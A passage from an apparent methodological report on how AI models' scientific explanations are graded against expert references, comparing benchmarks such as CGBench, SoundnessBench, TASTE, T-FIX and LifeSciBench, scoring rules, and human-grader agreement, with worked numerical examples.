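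Commissioning new text avoids this problem because the builder can specify the evidence, the question and the level of detail, but it is expensive. In the legal study, experts spent roughly an hour on each decision while learning the method, and costs of thousands of euros limited the main comparison to ten cases.

### What the curator knew and the model did not

A reference explanation can leave out a lot. ClinGen's notes are sometimes so short that Queen and colleagues warned CGBench's judge that one explanation might be much shorter than the other and still make the same argument. The curator's two-sentence note on the invented enzyme paper doesn't mention the splicing experiment, and a reader can't tell whether the curator overlooked it, thought it irrelevant or thought the point too obvious to write down. The note also gives the three repeats and the forty comparison variants equal prominence,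 although omitting the comparison variants would be much worse than omitting the repeats.

The rules behind a note may also have changed, because expert panels revise their guidelines. Most of the variant records in CGBench do not state which version the curator used, so Queen and colleagues gave the model the newest version that was older than the record. Suppose a curator wrote a note in May, the panel changed its rules in June, and ClinGen published the note in July. The model would receive the June rules, and the judge would compare its explanation with reasons based on the old rules.

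It is unclear how often this happens. Queen and colleagues found that the panels' guidelines closely resemble one another. For 62% of the codes, more than three-quarters of the panels that use the code share a standard definition. But they compared different panels, not successive versions of one panel's guidelines. The guidelines were also inconsistent about which codes a panel allowed, and curators had sometimes used codes that their panel listed as "not applicable".

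Missing evidence has a more direct effect. If the curator's reason depends on a table in a supplementary file, a model that received only the main text can give that reason only by guessing or from memory. It may find another argument in the text, but the judge would have to reject it. Some codes also require evidence from several papers. Queen and colleagues removed such items from the verification task so that the model would have every paper the curator had cited.

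Peer reviews have a similar problem, and one benchmark lets us estimate its size. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a well-designed study from a badly designed one before anyone has run it. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. The labels came from the soundness scores given by the conference's reviewers, who had read the whole paper, including the results.

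To check the labels, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals using the same text the models saw. The following counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Researcher: sound | Researcher: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 |

The two sources agreed on 80% of the proposals, for a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers rejected 42% of the proposals that the reviewers had rated as sound, but accepted only 8% of those rated unsound. Good results may have reassured the reviewers, or the extracted text may have lost details that made a design convincing. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of the difference is probably ordinary disagreement.

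Even so, the choice of standard made little difference to the main finding. On these 327 proposals, the 12 models approved an average of 65.3% of those the reviewers labelled unsound and 64.8% of those the researchers labelled unsound. On the full set of 1,099, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. Prompting them to be strict cut this to 19.9%, but they then recognised only 36.2% of the sound proposals. An imperfect standard can reveal a failure this large, but it would be much less useful for separating two models a few points apart.

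### Several sound reasons for one answer

People who agree on an answer often disagree about why it is right. For example, a judge on the European Court of Human Rights who accepts a ruling but not the majority's reasons can write a concurring opinion. If a benchmark used only the majority's text as its reference, the concurring opinion would get a failing grade for its explanation despite reaching the same ruling.

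Models' explanations differ from experts' in the same way. On the Spanish residency exam, the judge rated most of the models' reasons as valid but different from the physician's.

One of Ho and colleagues' examples shows such a difference. A paper proposed training a speech system on sound and video together and then running it on only one of the two, partly to save computing power. According to the conference's summary, the reviewers mainly objected to unfair comparisons, missing tests of the method's separate parts and a lack of novelty. GPT-5.4, which saw only the plan, also found too few tests of the separate parts, and added that the plan included no way to measure the promised gain in efficiency. The efficiency criticism is reasonable given the text GPT-5.4 had read, but it would earn no credit if graded against the reviewers' summary. GPT-5.4 still rated the proposal as sound, so its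 label was wrong by the reviewers' standard even though some of its criticisms were good.

A simple calculation shows how much this can lower a score. Suppose each expert gives one reason for an answer, and a share *pᵢ* of experts would give reason *i*. The chance that two randomly chosen experts give the same reason is

match = Σ pᵢ²

If 80% of curators would cite the enzyme test and 10% would cite each of two other sound experiments, two curators would cite the same experiment 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). If the three experiments were equally popular, they would agree only 33% of the time. A model that reasoned exactly like a curator would get the same scores even though it made no mistakes.

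Real explanations often cite more than one experiment, so the true figures could be higher. GPT-4o's best explanation score on CGBench was about 70%, but the benchmark has no explanations from a second curator, so we can't tell whether another expert would have scored 95% or 65%.

### When experts disagree about what is sound

Experts may also reject one another's reasons. In a study by Namazov and colleagues, four legal experts tried to reduce such disagreement by drafting rules for judging whether passages from a case supported a finding that the state had violated someone's rights. They labelled three decisions independently, discussed their differences and rewrote the rules. They then repeated this in three more rounds, with four, two and three new decisions.

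After these twelve pilot decisions, the experts judged short passages that two computer methods had picked out as important to a classifier's prediction. On a scale similar to kappa that allows for more than two graders, their agreement was 0.73 for one method's passages and 0.53 for the other's. The experts rejected more than 90% of the passages, many of which were broken fragments, so these figures depend on the few they accepted. The team later stopped grading passages one at a time because a single passage contained too little information about the case.

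For the main study, Expert A selected passages from ten cases. Expert A saw the facts but not the Court's reasoning, which made the evidence comparable with the classifier's. However, Expert A knew the Court had found a violation, and so was looking for support for a known answer. Expert B then read only the selected passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

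Expert B found that one method's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other method's did in seven. Expert A's passages were far more sufficient, partly because they were whole paragraphs that kept the order of events. The disagreement in the study's title is therefore between experts and software. The study doesn't show how often two lawyers would select the same passages, because only Expert A selected any for these ten cases. But asking a second expert whether a reference is sufficient by itself is a useful check that designers of other benchmarks could adopt.

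Experts disagree more when no ruling or experiment can settle the question. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their differences and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

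| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

*Comparisons between proposals written for the same research question. Chance is 50%.*

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only for the 65 of 353 preferences in which researchers were highly confident afterwards. The benchmark uses only these confident judgements, and only where the researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A limit on how often one proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

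Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they had to combine scores from different people to get this figure. In a shorter account of the work, they report 83% agreement for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others were close to chance, even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues rank among the best on general tests of AI agents.

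Part of the gap arises because the 
researchers and the models often judged the proposals by different criteria. Both were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the research question behind it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs that came from different research questions, which implies that it agreed with only about four of the labels on the other 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the research question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

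The experts also judged quickly, with about six minutes per proposal scheduled for scoring and four for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also estimated ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

TASTE grades preferences, so its percentages don't directly measure agreement on explanations. Random guessing would get half of its pairs right but would almost never match an expert's explanation. Curators can also settle many disagreements by going back to the paper, while nobody yet knows which research proposals would have succeeded. Grading explanations still requires a human comparison, however. A model that agreed with 77% of TASTE's labels would be doing as well as another researcher, so it would be misleading to count the other 23% as errors. The table also suggests that a builder who lets two experts talk until they agree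 should check the result with a third, since the two may have persuaded only each other.

### What filtering for agreement removes

Both TASTE and SoundnessBench discard cases where the experts' judgement was unclear. SoundnessBench started with 35,209 submissions, kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores, then dropped those with middling averages. After a check that the extracted text was accurate, 1,099 remained, or about 3%. TASTE's 92 pairs involve only 50 of its 135 proposals.

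Discarding cases on which experts disagree makes sense because if they split evenly, a model's score is mostly chance. But the discarded cases are often the ones where a reader most needs good reasons. Anyone can look up the evidence code for a variant with one decisive experiment, but curators have to argue for a code when two laboratories report opposite results or a test has barely enough comparison variants.

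Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement in their researchers' discussions. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one did not know about relevant earlier work, all problems that more care would fix. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. A filter that removes all disagreements discards these differences in judgment along with the avoidable problems.

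Filtering out contested cases can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are clear and 30 are contested, and a model gives sound reasons for 90% of the clear cases and 50% of the contested ones. Its true rate is 78%, but it would score 90% on a benchmark that drops the contested cases. It would also rank above a second model that gives sound reasons for 85% of the clear cases and 80% of the contested ones, although the second model's true rate is higher, at 83.5%.

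A benchmark builder could keep cases where experts disagree and report them separately. The reference explanation for each case would set out the main positions and the fact or assumption that divides them. A model would earn credit for identifying that fact or assumption, whichever side it took. This takes more work than recording a majority vote, because someone also has to write down the minority's argument.

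### References that the model may have read

Curators' notes, ICLR reviews and court rulings are public, so the reference may be in a model's training data. A model that has memorized a curator's note can repeat the note's reasons without understanding the paper, and the judge would score the answer as a perfect match.

Queen and colleagues argue that CGBench's design limits this risk. ClinGen's pages list a paper's catalogue number but not its text, the code definitions are in a separate database, and the prompts are new. These features make it harder for a model to have learned the whole task, but it could still have memorized a note.

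On the 15 or so records newer than the models' training data, precision on exact codes fell from 0.393 to 0.267 for GPT-4o, from 0.368 to 0.267 for Llama 4 and from 0.431 to 0.280 for o4-mini. Queen and colleagues call the drop modest, but with so few records it could be due to chance, or the true effect could be large. The explanation scores can't show which, because they cover only correct codes and GPT-4o got only about four of the recent records right.

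Memorization is less of a problem for SoundnessBench. Ho and colleagues tested models on 2026 submissions that were probably too recent to be in their training data, and the models approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% in the full set. They also point out that a model that remembered the reviewers' verdicts should have rejected more of the weak proposals. Memorization would therefore make the failure they report look smaller, whereas in CGBench it would inflate the explanation scores.

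New, unpublished references are the safest way to avoid grading a model on explanations it has memorized. Baig and colleagues share TASTE only on request, which at least keeps the labels off the open web. For notes that are already public, a benchmark builder could give a model the first half of each note and check whether it reproduces the rest, but this test would miss a model that has learned a curator's reasons without the wording.

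### How to improve the references

The most direct way to allow for several sound reasons is to collect several references. Queen and colleagues cite one medical benchmark, MedExQA, that has multiple explanations for its questions. If a model passes when it matches any of *k* experts, and gives reasons in the same proportions as they do, its chance of passing is

1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

With three references instead of one, the chance that a sound explanation matches at least one reference rises from 66% to 85% when one reason is dominant, and from 33% to 70% when three are equally popular. Explanations that give rare but sound reasons would still fail fairly often. The references should come from people who worked independently, since three curators who had discussed the paper might all cite the same experiment.

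A curator can also mark which parts of a reference are essential. For the invented paper, the curator might require the loss of enzyme activity and the comparison variants, mark the three repeats as optional, and accept the rescue experiment as an alternative. The curator could add that the splicing result does not support PS3, so a grader would know that an explanation that relies on it is wrong. Existing notes lack this information, so someone who knows the rules has to go back to the paper and add it.

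Having an expert review all 2,680 of CGBench's explanations would be a lot of work. Reviewing only the mismatches would be less. With 30 examples, GPT-4o chose the right code for about 110 items, and the judge rejected roughly 30 of its explanations. An expert with the full paper, including its supplementary files, could decide whether the model was wrong, the curator was wrong or both had a good argument. The expert should not know which text came from the curator, because knowing could bias the verdict. A sample of the matches needs the same review, since a model and a curator can make the same mistake.

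When the expert accepts a new argument, the builder can add it to the references. This makes the standard fairer over time, but it favours models whose mismatches the expert has already reviewed. A later model that cites an experiment nobody has considered will fail until someone reviews its mismatches too.

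## How is an explanation turned into a score?

A benchmark builder who has good references still needs a rule for scoring explanations against them. These rules range from simple counts of shared words to dozens of criteria that experts wrote for a single question. The choice matters because two rules can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, a family of measures that dates from 2004, counts the words or phrases that two texts share. Researchers designed it for grading summaries. In its simplest version, precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the model's text. F1 combines the two:

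F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's text + words in the reference)

The expert's explanation of the invented enzyme paper has 33 words. Answer A has 21, and 17 of them also appear in the expert's text, so its F1 is 34/54, or 0.63. Answer B, which gives splicing as the cause, shares only "so" and "the" with the expert's text and has an F1 of 0.09.

Suppose a model repeats the expert's explanation but changes one word, so that it ends "so the result is no evidence of damage". The two texts share 32 of their 33 words, so F1 is 0.97. That is far above answer A's score, although the conclusion is the opposite of the expert's. Changing "8%" to "80%" instead would give the same score. Counting pairs of neighbouring words rather than single words only lowers the score to 0.94, because 30 of the 32 pairs still match.

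Word overlap is fast and gives the same result every time, but e-SNLI had already found that a similar measure, BLEU, could not separate good explanations from bad ones. Word overlap may be more useful for detecting memorisation, because a model whose explanation overlaps almost perfectly with a curator's public note has probably seen the note.

### Comparing embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. To compare two lists, a and b, a program usually calculates their cosine similarity:

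cos = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. This method can detect a paraphrase. For example, "The protein lost more than nine-tenths of its function" shares few words with the expert's explanation, but their embeddings should be close.

An explanation that contradicts the expert's may also have a high similarity to it, because both cover the same topics. In an embedding of only ten numbers, for example, nine might represent topics, such as enzymes and cell lines, and the tenth might represent whether the evidence points to damage. If all ten are 1 for the expert's explanation, reversing the conclusion changes the tenth to −1, and the similarity is still (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. An explanation that reached the right conclusion from another experiment might have a 1 in five places and a 0 in the rest. Its similarity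 would be lower, at 5/√(10 × 5), or about 0.71.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear meanings. Some embedding models separate opposites better than others, so a builder should test a model on contradictions like these before using it.

### Asking a judge to compare two explanations

A judge model that reads both texts can detect that "no evidence" reverses the conclusion. It can give a yes-or-no verdict, as in CGBench, or a score from 1 to 5, as in Saadat and Fellay's study of functional evidence.

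With a yes-or-no verdict, the judge should pass answer A and reject both answer B and the altered copy of the expert's text. A five-point scale can also show how close an explanation came, but the same mark can mean different things. Answer A might get a 4 for leaving out the three repeats, while an explanation that includes everything might get a 4 for reporting 18% activity instead of 8%. The average mark would not distinguish omissions from errors.

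A finer scoring scale can work worse than a coarser one. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) first asked a judge to score explanations from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They could not say what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6, and the scores changed between runs and with small changes to the prompt. They switched to three labels, "complete", "partial" and "none", which their experts found easier to check.

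With either kind of verdict, the standard is still one expert's explanation.

### Expert criteria for a whole task

T-FIX replaces the reference explanation with a single list of criteria for each task. For predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is that people over 65 are more likely to deteriorate quickly and die. Because the list doesn't depend on a particular patient, a judge can use it to grade new explanations without further help from experts.

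Havaldar and colleagues made the lists by having OpenAI's o3 search the literature and draft criteria for each task. Ten experts then removed, added and revised criteria, but left about 90% of the drafts unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have accepted criteria they would not have written themselves. Starting from a draft could also have made it harder for them to notice missing criteria.

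A similar list for PS3, the code for functional studies, might include these criteria:

- The variant protein works much less well than the normal one.
- The test separates variants of known effect.
- The researchers repeated the test and reported how much the results varied.
- The tested material did not come from the patient.
- In a rescue experiment, the normal gene restores function and the variant gene does not.

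T-FIX then grades an explanation in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** A judge model splits the explanation into separate claims and merges claims that repeat the same point.
2. **Filtering.** The judge discards claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the model's answer. About 77% of claims pass.
3. **Grouping.** For each criterion, the judge gathers the related claims and labels the group complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
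4. **Averaging.** Each claim takes the value of its best group, or 0 if it has no group. The score is the mean over all claims, including the discarded ones, which count as 0.

If n is the number of claims, the formula is

score = (1/n) Σᵢ (highest value among the groups that contain claim i)

Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping stage after experts pointed out that some criteria need several facts. One sepsis criterion, for example, requires at least two warning signs, so a claim about temperature alone can't meet it. They use the highest value because a claim that fully supports one criterion should not lose credit for being only loosely related to another.

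Suppose a model assigns PS3 to the invented variant and makes five claims.

| Claim | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme kept 8% of its normal activity. | Meets a criterion | 1 |
| The test separated forty variants of known effect. | Meets a criterion | 1 |
| The researchers repeated the test. | Partly meets a criterion, since it does not mention how much the results varied | 0.5 |
| The shorter RNA copies produce a protein that cannot work. | Discarded, because the paper contradicts it | 0 |
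| The disease is rare. | Discarded, because it does not explain the code | 0 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5, or 0.5. The false claim about splicing lowers the score no more than the harmless remark about the disease does, although only the false claim could mislead a curator.

If the values of the other claims stay the same, an extra claim raises the score only when its own value is above the current average. A model that stopped after the first two claims would score 1, but adding the third, which is true and relevant, would lower its score to 0.83.

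### What T-FIX found

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models on 100 examples from each of seven tasks. They used four prompts, from a simple request for an answer and an explanation to instructions that made the model question itself or split the problem into parts.

| Field | Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Estimate properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
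| Cosmology | Classify supernovae and other objects from their changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Psychology | Rate the politeness of a message | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Psychology | Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Medicine | Find safe and unsafe areas in an image of gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Medicine | Predict cardiac arrest from a heart recording | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Medicine | Predict sepsis from patient records | 0.30 | 0.56 |

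*Average scores across six models and four prompts.*

Havaldar and colleagues suggest that the medical scores are lower because clinical reasoning combines many signs. The medical criteria may also be stricter. A claim that advanced age is a risk factor for sepsis gets only partial credit because the criterion specifies age 65. In the politeness task, pointing out that the speaker wrote "thank you" is enough for full credit. The scores are therefore better for comparing models on one task than for comparing fields.

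The self-questioning prompt produced a lower score than the simple one in 36 of 42 comparisons. The prompt may have made the explanations worse, but explanations that list doubts also contain more claims that match no criterion, and the formula lowers the score for those claims even if the doubts are reasonable.

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's accuracy and how well its explanations met the criteria. With the simple prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 68% of the cardiac arrest predictions right and scored 0.53 for its explanations, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right and scored 0.68. On the supernova task, GPT-5-mini scored 0.89 for its explanations but got only 19% of the answers right.

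The supernova result is possible because the filter checks whether a claim helps explain the model's own answer, not the correct one. A model can cite the features an astronomer would look at and still choose the wrong type of object. This is a reason to report accuracy alongside the explanation score.

The tests can't rule out a weak correlation, however. With 100 examples, each had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20. Grading errors would also make a real correlation look weaker. If half the variation in the explanation scores were random error, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.5).

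In a small validation study, six of the paper's authors, all machine learning PhD students trained by the experts, checked 35 examples. They gave half credit for partly correct output and rated the extraction stage 94% accurate, filtering and grouping 87%, and the final labels 92%. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.72, 0.40 and 0.41 respectively. The annotators reviewed the judge's output instead of grading the explanations from scratch, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

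The choice of judge can also change the ranking. Havaldar and colleagues report that three judge models mostly agreed on the best and worst models. But on the surgery task, GPT-5.2 Pro came last of six when GPT-5-mini was the judge, second with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and first with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Rubrics for single tasks

Each rubric applies to only one question, and an explanation's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. Answer A scores 5/5 on the rubric for the invented paper, with two points for citing the enzyme experiment and one for each of three details.

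OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026) applies this method to 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, with 19,020 criteria in total, or about 25 per task. Each scientist had a PhD and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They were asked to make each criterion specific, limit it to a single point and avoid rewarding the same thing twice. Reviewers checked that each question asked for whatever its rubric rewarded.

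LifeSciBench reports an average score and a pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which a response earns at least 70% of the points. OpenAI gives both because a response can be useful without being complete.

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

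The models rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them differ in size. GPT-Rosalind's average score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, and its pass rate is 40% higher. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed in fewer than 20% of its attempts.

Readers need to know whether a LifeSciBench result is an average score or a pass rate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed results of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without labelling them as either. The newer models are only slightly ahead of GPT-Rosalind if these are average scores, but very far ahead if they are pass rates.

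A rubric can also show what kind of reasoning improved. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.086 higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms and 0.079 higher on designing experiments, but only 0.001 higher on producing exact outputs such as DNA sequences. A judge's single verdict on the whole response would not show these differences.

### How points decide what matters

The points in a rubric determine how much the conclusion counts. In one LifeSciBench task, the model has to decide whether experiments in mice carrying human immune cells are enough to support an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Of the rubric's 72 points, 5 are for concluding that the experiments are not enough, and the other 67 are for identifying specific limitations, such as the missing effects outside the brain.

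A response that gave only the correct verdict would score 7%. One that listed every limitation but still called the evidence sufficient could score 93% and pass. The second response would be odd, but its score shows that this rubric gives the label little weight. At the other extreme, a rubric for a DNA-cloning task consists mostly of exact sequences, which a program could check almost as easily as a label.

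The points also determine which omissions are serious. Another task is to critique a study that used an "ageing clock", which estimates age from chemical marks on DNA. The researchers concluded that liver disease speeds up ageing of the liver.

| Group of faults | Points | Score if a response finds all the other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the ageing clock | 18 | 74% (pass) |
| Data cleaning and correction | 24 | 65% (fail) |
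| Handling of duplicate measurements | 26 | 62% (fail) |

A response could pass without finding anything wrong with how the researchers used the ageing clock, even though their main conclusion depends on it. Many reviewers would consider that the worst omission. A builder could prevent this by making some criteria compulsory, so that missing any one of them fails the response regardless of its total score.

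### Short answers and research tasks

*FrontierScience*, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, has 100 olympiad-style questions with short answers and 60 research tasks graded with rubrics. Each research task has a 10-point rubric, and a response needs at least 7 points to succeed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 got 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks at launch.

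The rubrics can award more points for explaining a result than for only naming it. One item in a sample rubric from OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) concerns a molecule's magnetic resonance spectrum. A response earns a full point for explaining how the pattern arises from the molecule's electrons, half a point for identifying the pattern without a clear explanation, and nothing for misreading it.

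The two parts contain different questions, and each research task should take a scientist at least three to five hours, so the drop from 77% to 25% does not measure how much harder it is to explain an answer than to give one. Isolating the effect of the grading method would require grading the same responses on both their final answers and their reasoning.

The pass mark may also make 25% look worse than it is. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

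| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of earning at least 7 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 70% | 65% |

Under these assumptions, a model with a 25% success rate would earn about 54% of the points. This is only a rough guide, because real items are not independent. A model that misunderstands a question tends to lose several points at once. Still, it shows how a small improvement in the average score can produce a large jump in the pass rate.

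A rubric is also only as fair as its criteria. Wang and colleagues tell their judge to treat the rubric as correct even if it seems wrong. This keeps grading consistent, but an explanation that uses a valid approach the rubric's writer did not expect will lose points.

The same risk arises when the criteria come from a real decision. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had when it chose its next experiment, and asked them to choose one. Each of the 20 tasks has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of them on average and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents may have lost some points for choosing reasonable experiments that the laboratory did not choose.

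Using one-sentence hints, Reilly and colleagues found that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it without prompting. A rubric can detect this kind of failure because it gives points for things that the question doesn't mention.

### The same explanations under four methods

The methods give conflicting results even on short explanations of the invented paper. The table compares answers A and B with the altered copy of the expert's text and an explanation based only on the rescue experiment: "Cells that lacked the enzyme recovered with the normal gene but not with the variant gene."

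| Explanation | Word overlap (F1) | Judge with one reference | Criteria for the whole task | Rubric for this paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.63 | Match | 1.0 | 5/5 |
| Answer B (splicing) | 0.09 | No match | 0 | 0/5 |
| Rescue experiment only | 0.24 | No match | 1.0 | 0/5 |
| Expert's text ending "no evidence of damage" | 0.97 | No match | 0.7 | 5/5 |

*The last three columns assume that the judge makes no mistakes.*

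The rescue experiment earns credit only under the task-wide criteria, because they cover any good functional evidence, not just the evidence this expert chose.

The altered text gets full marks on the rubric because it contains all four facts and the rubric has no criterion for the conclusion. It gets 0.7 under the task-wide criteria, since four of its five claims are still true and relevant. The expert's original text would probably also get 0.7, because T-FIX discards claims that merely restate the answer and would score "good evidence of damage" as 0, just like "no evidence of damage". Both methods need a separate check that the explanation supports its label.

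### Dividing by claims or by points

T-FIX divides by the number of claims the model made, so its score resembles precision, while a rubric divides by the number of points available, so its score resembles recall.

Suppose two models both assign PS3 to the invented variant. Model X writes only that the enzyme kept 8% of its normal activity. Model Y reports the activity, the forty comparison variants and the laboratory cell line. It adds that the disease is rare and that the enzyme breaks down sugar. It also wrongly claims that the shorter RNA copies produce a protein that cannot work.

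| Model | Claims | Claims that meet a criterion | T-FIX score | Rubric points | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Model X scores higher under T-FIX, which doesn't deduct points for leaving out the comparison variants, but model Y scores higher under the rubric because irrelevant and false claims don't lower its score there. With a 70% pass mark, model X would fail.

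Combining the two scores doesn't settle the matter, because someone has to decide how much each one counts. If T-FIX's score is P and the rubric's is R, the general form of F1 is

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to R. With equal weight (β = 1), model X wins by 0.75 to 0.67. If completeness matters twice as much (β = 2), model Y wins by 0.83 to 0.65.

The right balance depends on the reader. A curator who will read the paper anyway may prefer model X, because its one claim is true and quick to check. Someone who relies on the explanation instead of the paper needs to know about the comparison variants, but could also be misled by model Y's false claim.

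Rubrics can subtract points for errors. If the rubric subtracted two points for the false claim about splicing, model Y would also get 60%, and if it subtracted three, model Y would get 40% and lose. Liu and colleagues allow criteria that penalise a response, but all their published sample rubrics only award points. Without penalties, a longer response has more chances to earn points and little risk. OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

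Adjusting scores for length discourages padding, but treats a useful caveat and a false statement of the same length alike. Penalties are more precise, but the rubric writer has to predict the errors. T-FIX's filter checks every claim against the input, so it doesn't depend on such predictions. A builder could therefore use a rubric to find omissions and a claim-by-claim check to find errors, and publish the two results separately.

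## How reliable are human and machine graders?

The comparison of scoring methods assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Real judges make mistakes, and researchers usually estimate how often by comparing a judge's verdicts with experts' verdicts. But experts also disagree with one another, so a judge that disagrees with an expert may still be right.

### How often do people agree?

Markers agree most when they follow a detailed scheme for a problem with a definite solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected high-school students' written solutions to mathematics exam problems, and a second person re-marked 50 of them. The two markers gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked models' answers to open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed on 94.5% of 200 yes-or-no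 criteria (kappa = 0.82).

Health advice is harder to grade. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether the same response met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of these cases. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements (kappa 0.51). Experts who graded professional reasoning tasks for *PRBench* (2025) agreed slightly more (kappa 0.59).

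Agreement also depends on which part of the reasoning people grade. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave a model patients' laboratory reports and asked three physicians to grade its responses on 1,296 criteria. They compared each physician's grades with those of the other two, and a fourth settled any dispute between those two. The average kappa was 0.81, but for criteria about applying medical evidence to the patient, the three physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. A benchmark that grades reasons depends heavily on such judgements.

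### What makes markers agree more?

Judge models agree more closely with human graders when there are fewer verdicts to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared their grades on reports by AI research agents using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three possible verdicts, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

Part of that gain arises because two graders are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. If the verdicts were evenly spread, random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. Measured from those baselines, the graders went from roughly a third of the possible agreement to a little under half, which is a much smaller improvement than 20 points suggests.

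Graders disagree more when information is missing. In HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, which would raise a disagreement rate of 15% to about 31%. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer. A genetics benchmark could probably reduce disagreement by telling graders exactly which text the model received and which version of the rules applied.

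Training markers to be equally strict may achieve less. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians cut the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly disagreed about particular cases. Discussion doesn't reliably help either. In TASTE, researchers agreed with outside colleagues no more often after talking to a partner.

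Adding markers is more promising. Suppose every verdict has a correct answer and each marker gets it wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that two markers disagree, and the chance that a majority of three is wrong, are

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

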